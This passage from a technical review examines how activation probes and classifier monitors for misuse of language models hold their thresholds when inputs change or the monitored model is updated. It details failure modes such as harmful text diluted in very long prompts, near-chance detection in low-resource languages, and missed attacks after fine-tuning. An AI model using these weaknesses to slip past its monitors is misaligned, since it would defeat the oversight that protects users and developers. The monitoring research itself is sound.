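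Like a probe, self-assessment saves computation by reusing intermediate results the model has already stored for the conversation. The model only has to process the instruction and write a few more tokens. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at less than 2%.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those the classifier had marked as high priority. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, which can be quite different from recall. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of those 1,000 flagged conversations, and between 580 and 780 of the 780 are harmful. It may also catch some or all of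 the 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed, so its recall could be anything from 58% to 98%.

The false-positive rate has the same problem, because a harmful conversation that self-assessment catches but the stronger classifier misses counts as a false positive. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so some of its apparent false positives may well be correct detections.

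Training on a classifier's judgements can distort the result in the opposite direction. Alfano and colleagues used the same multi-step language-model procedure to label both their training and test chunks. A probe that had learned the procedure's mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them, and Kimi K3 would be marked wrong for disagreeing. The procedure also left chunks unlabelled when its possible answers conflicted, which removed some of the hardest cases from the test. According to 凤凰网, Claude likewise learned to assess itself from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the classifier that supplied the test labels makes the same mistakes as that model, part of the 78% comes from Claude imitating those mistakes.

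A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for a system that blocks users, but Anthropic uses self-assessment only in the background. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. At a 1% rate, if errors were independent, a harmless account with 50 conversations would have a 39% chance of at least one flag but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. Errors are unlikely to be independent for an account that does legitimate security research all day, so grouping protects such users much less.

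## Whether a threshold holds when the inputs change

A threshold that flags 1% of one set of benign inputs may flag a much larger or smaller share of another, even if the monitored model and the probe stay the same. For example, Gao's AgentDojo threshold exceeded its false-positive limit when apparently only the user tasks differed. Two larger studies of monitors for cyber misuse, one at Google and one at Reflection AI, kept thresholds fixed and measured errors on several kinds of input.

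### Nine test sets and one threshold

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on four benign sets and five attack sets. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, threshold-setting and test data, and some kinds of input appeared only in the test data.

| Test set | Same kind used in training | Same kind used to set the threshold | Weight of an error |
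|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | 50 |
| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | 50 |
| Short harmless security questions | yes | no | 2 |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | yes | no | 2 |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | 5 |
| Attacks over several turns | yes | no | 5 |
| Long attacks | no | no | 5 |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | 5 |
| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | no | no | 5 |

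Even the ordinary short prompts differed between stages. The user traffic for training came from one Google service, and the traffic for setting thresholds and testing came from another. None of the prompts for setting thresholds involved coding, while all the test prompts did.

Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by adding the contents of related GitHub repositories to short requests. The resulting prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The benign requests came from the short test set, so a difference between the short and long false-positive rates should come mostly from the added code. They placed the harmful requests at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. They discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests appeared in the training data.

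Only two of the nine kinds of input affected the threshold, ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The threshold minimized 50 times the false-positive rate on the prompts plus 5 times the miss rate on the attacks. With these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if it catches at least one more percentage point of attacks for every 0.1 percentage points it adds to the false-positive rate. The threshold therefore has no fixed false-positive target, and the calculation does not take input length into account.

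Kramár and colleagues then used the same weights to compare the finished monitors on all nine sets. Their published results match the formula

weighted error = (50·A + 5·M + 2·H) / 57,

where A is the average false-positive rate on the two ordinary sets, M is the average miss rate on the five attack sets, and H is the average false-positive rate on the two sets of hard negatives. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have a weighted error of 500/57, or 8.8%, which is a useful baseline for the results below.

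### Why long inputs break probes

Taking the mean over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage more as the prompt gets longer. Suppose that a probe's weighted sum is 5 for each token of a 100-token harmful request and −5 for every other token. In a 500-token prompt, the mean is −3, which is easy to tell from a harmless prompt's mean of −5. In a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is about −4.999. Ordinary variation between harmless prompts would hide a difference of 0.001, so no threshold could reliably separate the harmful prompt from harmless ones.

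An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns to give relevant tokens more weight. This delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful request accounts for 96% of the total weight in the 500-token prompt but only 1.1% in the 900,000-token prompt.

A maximum has the opposite problem, because every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each benign token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

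Kramár and colleagues tried two kinds of probe that keep a long prompt from diluting a short passage's effect on the score. MultiMax has several "heads", each of which scores every token differently, and adds up the highest score from each head. The rolling-window probe, which they selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

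### What happened at the fixed thresholds

The table gives results for six of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the text of the prompts according to written instructions.

| Monitor | FPR, ordinary short | FPR, ordinary long | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error, all nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
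| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

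On short prompts, all seven monitors had false-positive rates of about 1% or less and miss rates between 8% and 14%. On long prompts, the two probes that average over the whole text missed nearly all attacks, and the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged most harmless requests. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed these failures.

A monitor that reads the text can still miss long attacks more often than short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model given the same instructions, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

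These failures only partly show up in the weighted error. Each attack set contributes 1/57 of its miss rate to the total, so missing every long attack would add only 1.75 percentage points. The attention probe missed 87.88% of them and still had a weighted error of 3.53%, lower than Flash Lite's 3.71%. False alarms on long ordinary prompts count 25 times as much, which is why the 20-head MultiMax probe had more than four times the weighted error of a monitor that never raised an alarm. The linear probe with a moving average did about as well as such a monitor.

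Some of the failures on long prompts come from the threshold, not the ranking. Kramár and colleagues also report results with a weight of 1 instead of 5 for missed attacks, which leads to higher thresholds. With the lower weight, the 20-head MultiMax probe's false-positive rate on long prompts fell from 82.1% to 23.4%, and it still missed only 0.9% of long attacks, but its miss rate on known jailbreaks rose from 8% to 57%. The weights also influence which training run they kept, so the two sets of results may come from different probes.

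An operator could set a separate threshold for very long inputs, since a prompt's length is known before the probe finishes scoring it. If token scores are independent and normally distributed, and the probe takes their maximum, a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold 4.3 standard deviations above the mean token score for 1,000-token prompts and 5.6 for 900,000-token prompts. A separate threshold would help a probe whose harmful passages still score higher than anything in a long benign prompt, but not a probe that averages token scores, because averaging over a long prompt has already removed the signal from the harmful passage.

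### Training on long inputs instead

The attention probe's failure came from its training data as well as its design. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on both short and long prompts, it missed 1.34% of long attacks. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in their processors' memory, so they had to keep moving data in and out during training. As a result, training required 22 times the resources of training on short prompts.

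The rolling-window probe came close to the same accuracy without any long training prompts. Its false-positive rate on long prompts corresponds to 10 of 812, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 2.3%, so it is not clearly different from the 1.17% of the probe trained with long prompts. However, Kramár and colleagues singled out this design after comparing test results, so its results are slightly optimistic. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that rewrites programs automatically, also found a design that did well on long inputs (a weighted error of 2.53%), but its search used some long prompts to score candidates.

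Each design was trained 100 times from different random starting points, and the run with the lowest error on the threshold-setting data was kept. Another run often performed much better on the test sets. The choice was based on short prompts, so it could not favor the runs that perform best on long ones.

### A threshold set on whole sessions

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI instead trained their Iris Cyber Probe on long recordings from the start. Their data consist of about 65,000 conversations, mostly between users and AI agents, with a median length of around 19,000 tokens. About half come from deployment. The rest come from an automated system that tries to provoke misuse and from two outside suppliers, Gray Swan and Handshake. Related conversations always stay in the same split, which keeps near-copies of training conversations out of the test set.

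At each token, the probe takes activations from one layer of Beam, the company's language model, and compresses them from 5,120 numbers to 64. It then updates a running memory of 128 numbers and computes a score from that memory, so the score can reflect earlier messages without averaging over the whole session. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

Alfano and colleagues labelled each chunk of a conversation separately, so the probe would learn to flag a harmful request but not the model's refusal. To test whether this helped, they trained otherwise identical probes with one label per session. In one of three such comparisons, the partial AUROC (up to a 10% false-positive rate, rescaled) for harmful requests was 0.896 with chunk labels and 0.654 with session labels. But session labels were slightly better for ranking whole sessions, at 0.960 against 0.943. Chunk labels are therefore most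 useful when the operator needs to intervene at the right moment.

The thresholds were set on 3,846 benign validation sessions in two steps. The first step set separate thresholds for user requests and for the model's actions and answers, because benign scores are distributed differently in the two. The second step moved both thresholds by the same amount until at most 1% of the validation sessions raised an alarm. Repeating the procedure with a 5% limit gave a second pair of thresholds. Both pairs stayed fixed in every later test.

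| Benign data | Cases | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sessions from the same sources | 3,454 | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Ordinary coding sessions (SWE-chat) | 3,217 | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Security questions (CyberSecEval) | 750 | 2.00% | 5.73% |

The thresholds held on new sessions from the same sources. At the 5% setting, the false-positive rate was 5.44% with a standard error of 0.52 percentage points, which is consistent with the target. The false-positive rate moved in opposite directions on the other two sets. At the 1% setting, it was about a tenth of the target on coding sessions and twice the target on security questions.

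At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.80% of chunks in the wholly benign test sessions and 5.73% of the stand-alone security questions. The likely reason is that the validation sessions were deliberately difficult. They resemble an attack more than ordinary coding does, but less than questions about security techniques do. Length doesn't explain the difference, because some coding sessions ran to a million tokens and gave the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm than a single question did.

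The increase in false positives on security questions is clear only at the stricter 1% setting. The rate there was 2.00%, and the interval given earlier starts at 1.1%, which is above the target. At the 5% setting, the rate was 5.73%, and its interval of about 4% to 8% includes the target. A test at the 5% setting alone would not have clearly shown that the stricter threshold was failing.

An operator who had only the coding sessions would conclude that the threshold was higher than necessary and might lower it to use the rest of the 1% false-positive allowance. That would push the false-positive rate on security questions further above the target. An operator who had only the security questions might raise the threshold, which would make the monitor miss more attacks in coding sessions, where false alarms were already rare.

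Recall also fell. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 94.7% of harmful requests in the test sessions but 78.7% of those in CyberSecEval. It flagged fewer benign requests there too, 5.73% compared with 10.5% in the test sessions (counting benign requests in sessions that also contained harm), so a lower threshold could have caught some of the missed requests. But the probe's partial AUROC for requests was also lower, 0.867 compared with 0.909, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Part of it may come from the labels, because Meta may not define a harmful request exactly as Reflection AI does.

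Whether the flag rate rose or fell also depended on the monitor. Two other probes with different designs flagged 2.13% and 2.40% of the security questions at the 1% setting, much like the Iris probe. The three language models in the earlier comparison flagged only 0.13% to 0.27%. Kimi K3's threshold was already somewhat stricter, flagging only 0.6% of the validation sessions because its whole-number scores produced ties, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

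Even the 5.44% on the familiar sources is an average of very different rates. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.48% of benign sessions from the synthetic data, 6.93% from deployment, 9.64% from Handshake and 19.30% from Gray Swan. The Gray Swan rate is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.57 percentage points, but the difference between the synthetic and deployment sessions is too large to be chance. A different mixture of the same four sources would have produced a different threshold.

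### Hard negatives of more than one kind

A set of hard negatives can also give false reassurance. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained simple probes for five open-weight models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a second set of harmful requests. The probes then flagged between 0% and 1.2% of the 250 prompts in XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

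He also tested them on 70 pairs of requests that share a topic and a similar form but ask for different things. For example, a request to analyze a malicious program for an authorized investigation uses much the same vocabulary as a request to adapt it for an attack. With the same thresholds, the probes flagged between 68.6% and 98.6% of the harmless requests in these pairs. The thresholds were set for high recall, not a low false-positive rate, so these figures do not predict how a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would behave. They do show that a good result on one set of hard negatives is weak evidence of a good result on another.

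The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a threshold has to work across all topics, and a harmless request about a dangerous topic could score higher than a harmful request about a milder one. When Schwarz used part of the paired data to choose a new threshold, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 23% and 33%. Other kinds of classifier trained on the original requests flagged no more than 21% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

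Classifiers trained on the paired requests did much better, reaching an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs for the three models he tested this way. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the probes had not learned to use it from the original training data. There were only 70 main pairs, all written by language models, so the exact rates are less informative than the contrast with XSTest.

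Hard negatives and a change of language can lower a probe's AUROC more together than either does alone. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the AUROC for a Qwen model was at least 0.977 in every language. They also trained and tested a probe on XSTest prompts, where harmful and harmless requests look alike. Its AUROC was 0.997 in English, 0.990 in Spanish, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

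Poor translation may account for some of the fall, especially in Amharic. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same on this measure, but compared with the easier prompts, AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The measure compares overlapping strings of letters, so it could miss a small error that changes whether a request is harmful.

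They report no results at a fixed threshold, but an AUROC of 0.561 is close to chance, so a new threshold would help little. They describe earlier research in which resetting the threshold with a few examples from each language restored many refusals. Such a reset may be enough when the harmless traffic is easy to recognize, but for hard negatives in Amharic, the operator would need a better probe.

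### Choosing which shifts to test

Choosing test inputs should start with the traffic the product receives, because the overall false-positive rate is an average of the rates for each kind of benign input, weighted by its share of benign traffic. If 90% of benign cases resembled the coding sessions and 10% resembled the security questions, the Iris probe at the 1% setting would flag 0.9 × 0.09% + 0.1 × 2.00%, or about 0.28% of them. With equal shares, it would flag about 1.05% and exceed the 1% target. An operator who measures each kind separately can redo this calculation when the mix of users changes.

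The easiest way to test the effect of length is to pad the same requests, as Kramár and colleagues did, because the requests stay constant. The padded prompts should reach the longest input the product accepts, and the harmful passage should appear in several positions. For natural sessions, results should be grouped by length. Alfano and colleagues found that all the monitors they compared ranked chunks less accurately when more text came before them, although only 29 of their sessions had chunks beyond 128,000 tokens.

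Tests with several turns need harmless conversations that develop in the same way as the attacks. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe with a moving average missed only 5% of attacks spread over several turns but flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. The probe they selected flagged 11% of these conversations and missed 26% of the attacks. Only 41 of its 3,175 training examples were attacks over several turns, so more such examples might help.

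A shift in topic is easy to confuse with a shift in product, because moving from a coding assistant to a general chatbot changes both. An operator should test the existing threshold on benign traffic from a second product before adding the monitor there. Leaving an entire topic out of both training and threshold selection gives some idea of how the monitor will perform on topics nobody anticipated.

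Each important language needs its own hard negatives, not just translations of easy prompts. These are preferably written by fluent speakers, so that translation errors do not affect the result. Hard negatives should also come from more than one source and include some that match the harmful requests in topic and some that match them only in wording.

Testing every combination of input changes is rarely possible. Three lengths, single and multiple turns, four topics and ten languages make 240 combinations. Supporting a claim that the false-positive rate is below 1% at 95% confidence takes at least 299 benign cases per combination, or 71,760 in total. It is more practical to test each change by itself, then add combinations that are common in the product's traffic or whose changes are likely to interact, such as hard negatives in languages with little training data. At least one kind of shift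 should be reserved for the final test and not used in any design decision.

New kinds of input will still appear after launch. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that tracks a classifier's scores for changes in their distribution. In 694 of 800 trials, it detected the change and raised no alarm on a matched stream of unchanged inputs. It was slowest to detect the change when Llama Guard, a text classifier, received text that switched between languages. A change in the scores shows that the inputs are different, but not whether the monitor now makes more mistakes, so someone still has to label a sample of the new traffic and measure the error rates again.

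## Whether a threshold holds when the monitored model is updated

When a developer updates a monitored model, keeping the old probe and threshold takes the least work. The probe's weights stay the same, but the activations it reads change, so the same prompt gets a different score. An update can be a new release, further training (fine-tuning), or quantization, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Quantization is easy to overlook, but according to *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), serving models in 4-bit form is standard practice, so a probe trained on the full-precision model may read altered activations as soon as it is deployed.

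### Why the same prompt gets a different score

If an update moves a prompt's activations by an amount Δ, the probe's weighted sum changes by

w·Δ = |w| × |Δ| × cos θ,

where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers and θ is the angle between them. Movement at right angles to the weights leaves the score unchanged, however large it is. Movement along them changes the score even if it is a tiny part of the total.

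Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, for 25 steps on two kinds of data. Training on general instructions shifted the average benign prompt by 28.9 standard deviations of an activation, and training on safety data shifted it by 51.2. Both shifts were within three degrees of perpendicular to the probe's weights, but the part along the weights was about −0.04 standard deviations for the general data and 2.1 for the safety data. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes benign prompts toward the probe's harmful side, though they ran each kind of training only once.

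Updating a model often shifts the activations of harmful and benign prompts in much the same way, so a probe's ranking of prompts can survive a large change in the activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average activation of safe prompts to that of unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

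The probes' decisions changed more. At the default threshold, where the estimated probability of harm is one half, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly keeps the concepts a model already represents but changes when and how strongly they appear in the activations, which could explain this increase.

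### Working out the new false-positive rate

A simple model predicts the new false-positive rate from two moments of the benign scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Suppose that benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the update, and with mean μ and standard deviation σ after it. If the threshold T stays fixed, then

new false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ).

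A threshold that flags 1% of benign cases is at T = 2.326. If every score rises by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.826 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false-positive rate becomes 3.4%. If the spread also grows by a factor of 1.2, the distance shrinks to 1.826 / 1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations, and the rate becomes 6.4%. The same change does more damage, relative to the target, when the target is stricter:

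| Target false-positive rate | After all scores rise by 0.5 | If the spread also grows by a factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.5% |

If harmful scores undergo the same shift and stretch, AUROC again doesn't change, but recall at the fixed threshold does. For the "equal" monitor from the earlier comparison (AUROC 0.95), recall rises from 50% to 69% with the shift alone and to 79% with the shift and stretch together. If all scores fall by 0.5 instead, the false-positive rate drops to 0.24% and recall to 31%.

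Shire and Kim tested a version of this model that doesn't assume normal scores. It takes each benign prompt's old score, applies the measured shift and stretch, and counts how many results reach the threshold. They recorded their predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer before they had any of the scores. The modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the combinations, compared with 73.0% for a model that used only the shift.

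Many of those were easy cases in which the rate barely changed. Among the 22 in which it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was close in 77% and the shift-only model in 41%, so the change in spread matters. The two-moment model needs benign scores from after the update, so it can explain a change in the rate but can't forecast the effect of an update the operator doesn't yet have.

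### When the ranking also suffers

Some updates damage the ranking itself. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. He then applied twelve updates to the models without changing the probes. Five were forms of quantization, and six used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices instead of the original weights. Three of the LoRA updates kept the matrices separate, and three merged them into the model. The twelfth update, QLoRA, applied LoRA to a quantized model.

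Duan judged the probes by AUROC, counting a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop and a final value below 0.70 as an operational failure.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The kind of monitor mattered almost as much as the kind of update. Across all updates, probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for requests the model should refuse. Even small changes in AUROC deserve attention. The high-stakes probes' median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but their median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. That recall figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 benign cases, so one or two of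 them determined the threshold.

Most of the loss came from the drift described earlier, since new probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This suggested a repair called realignment, which needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that approximates the old activations from the new ones. The old probe then scores A·x instead of the new activation x.

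Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer. Realignment repaired all 111 that were stale enough to need it. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the value back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but many results were far better. For example, the AUROC of the probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, from 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the success did not come from the fitting procedure alone.

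Duan did not measure the false-positive rate at a threshold fixed before the update. His results therefore show which updates worsen a probe's ranking of inputs, but not whether probes whose ranking was unaffected still meet their false-positive targets.

### Eighteen comparisons at a fixed threshold

Shire and Kim tested whether thresholds hold after a model update. They trained linear probes to recognize harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the monitored model with its successor. They made 18 comparisons across 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters, testing two of the updates twice with different prompt collections. To reduce the influence of any one split of the data, they divided the benign prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the results.

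The false-positive rate rose or fell by at least a factor of two in 8 of 9 comparisons in the first phase of the study and in 3 of 9 in the second. The table shows some of these comparisons.

| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
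| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base model to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of chat training | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

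The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the Mistral base model became a chat model. (The table gives this ratio as 17.4 instead of 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from the separate splits.) AUROC changed by 0.0058 in that comparison and by no more than that in any other. None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

In ten of the eleven damaged comparisons, the false-positive rate and recall both rose, and an operator would soon notice the extra alarms. The update from v0.1 to v0.2 of the Mistral chat model is more worrying, because the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value while recall halved. The operator would see fewer complaints and might think the monitor had improved. This happened in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate reliably how common such failures are.

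Five of the eleven no longer counted as damaged when Shire and Kim repeated the study with a 5% target. In those five, the ratio fell from 2.1–3.2 at the 1% target to 1.6–1.8 at 5%, which fits the pattern in the two-moment example.

We can't conclude from the two phases that turning a base model into a chat model damages a threshold more than later updates do, because the phases differed in several ways at once. In the first phase, every update started from a base model, and both versions received the bare prompt. In the second, nearly all the updates started from models with some chat training, which received the prompt in their usual chat format, and the probe averaged only over the user's message. Most first-phase comparisons also used a different prompt collection from the second phase. Shire and Kim selected the second-phase updates by a rule fixed in advance, but had no such rule for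 the first phase.

How the probe reads the prompt can reverse the result. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, the ratio for the OLMo 2 base model's update fell from 5.9 to 0.53. For the update from the Llama 3 chat model to Llama 3.1, it fell from 2.25 to 0.495, meaning that false positives roughly halved instead of roughly doubling. Shire and Kim also chose new layers for these probes, so the reading position may not explain the whole difference.

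These results are hard to reconcile with Duan's, since he found large drops in AUROC after more than 40% of the LoRA updates he tested. In Shire and Kim's experiments, LoRA updates lowered AUROC by a median of only about 0.009, and they have no explanation for the difference. The choice of layer may explain part of it. Shire and Kim report their main results at the layer where each probe worked best, while Duan pooled six fixed layers. At layers other than the best one, Shire and Kim also found larger drops, of up to 0.106.

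### Checks that need no new labels

After an update, an operator has the new model, the benign prompts that set the threshold, and perhaps some old labelled prompts. Shire and Kim compared four checks that use only these:

- The AUROC rule re-scores the old labelled prompts and warns if AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or is below 0.70.
- A general shift test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the whole distribution of benign scores before and after the update.
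- The estimated rate puts the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores into the normal formula above, once with the old values and once with the new. It warns if the result has at least doubled or halved.
- A direct recount compares how many stored benign prompts reach the threshold before and after.

They tried the checks on 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and layer from the first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate benign prompts had at least doubled or halved. On average, about 103 were damaged.

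| Check | Damaged combinations caught | False warnings among undamaged ones |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 0% |
| General shift test | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct recount | 93.6% | 11.4% |

The AUROC rule misses nearly everything because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The general shift test flags too much because it responds to any change in the scores, including changes among prompts that score far below the threshold. The estimated rate and the recount both measure how often scores reach the threshold, and they work about equally well. The recount is noisy because only about 10 of 1,000 stored prompts reach a 1% threshold before the update, so a few prompts can determine whether the rate seems to have doubled. The estimated rate uses all 1,000 scores but is reliable only if the normal curve roughly fits the upper end of the scores.

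About two thirds of these combinations were damaged, so a larger share of the warnings were correct than would be if damage were rarer. If only one update in ten were damaging, half of the warnings from the estimated rate would be correct, and only 19% of those from the general shift test. A false warning does little harm here, however, because the operator can respond by setting a new threshold, which takes no more data than the check did.

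Measuring how similar the old and new activations are is a poor substitute for these checks. When Llama 3 was updated to Llama 3.1, one common similarity measure was at least 0.993 at every layer, where 1 is a perfect match, yet the false-positive rate tripled. Tsatsos likewise found that the angle of rotation did not predict how much a probe's AUROC would change.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has moved, the operator can score the stored benign prompts with the updated model and choose a new threshold from those scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in all nine first-phase comparisons, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Each new threshold has the same sampling error as a first calibration, so the sample sizes worked out earlier apply again. The stored prompts must represent the traffic for which the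 operator set the original threshold. Both the prompts and the update must come from a source the operator trusts.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, extends the idea to every threshold. For each release of a security classifier, his method uses benign cases to convert raw scores to a fixed scale, on which a threshold of 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 to a rate of 0.1%. This suits an operator who blocks at one rate and sends cases for review at another, because neither threshold has to change after an update. In a test on credit card transactions, with about 60,000 benign cases for calibration, the false-positive rates at these two thresholds were 1.02% and 0.10% on new data. He did not test the method on activation probes.

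An operator cannot tell from benign prompts alone, however many there are, how an update has changed recall. Suppose an update raises all of the equal monitor's benign scores by 0.5, and the operator raises the threshold by 0.5 to match. Recall is then 50% if the harmful scores also rose by 0.5, but 31% if they did not move, and the benign scores are identical in both cases.

In Shire and Kim's tests, recall after the threshold was reset was close to its original level or higher in seven of the nine comparisons. In the other two, which used the Mistral base model, recall fell from 39.6% to 35.1% and from 71.3% to 62.6%. Berlin makes the same distinction and advises comparing recall at a fixed false-positive rate before choosing which model to release.

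Resetting the threshold using live traffic is riskier than using stored benign prompts. An operator could, for example, move the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. This works if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% in one of Shire and Kim's tests, the false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target, and recall was between 20% and 32%.

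### Repairing the probe

A new threshold is not enough if the ranking has deteriorated. Duan showed that realignment can restore the ranking, but the old threshold may still be wrong afterwards. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map to their first-phase models and kept the original threshold. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine comparisons with a flexible linear map, and in six with a map limited to shifts, rotations and reflections. None of these probes had lost much AUROC, so the test is weak evidence of how well realignment works on badly damaged ones. It does show that an operator who realigns a probe needs to measure the false-positive rate again and probably re-set the threshold.

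Another approach is to build probes that depend less on the exact activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. After an update, the operator runs the anchors through the new model and recomputes the angles. If the update rotated all the activations together, the angles and scores would stay the same. Real updates also change activations in other ways, but on two Qwen2.5 models these probes held up better than ordinary ones after both quantization and fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos judged them mainly by AUROC, so it is unknown whether a fixed threshold would also hold.

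Measuring recall requires labelled harmful prompts, whichever repair the operator chooses. A few dozen are enough to reveal a large loss. Of 50 prompts, the monitor on the Mistral chat model would have flagged about 37 before the update to v0.2 and 18 after it. Detecting a smaller loss, such as the fall from 71.3% to 62.6%, could take several hundred prompts, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the operator had already collected.

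## Whether results on synthetic data carry over to real traffic

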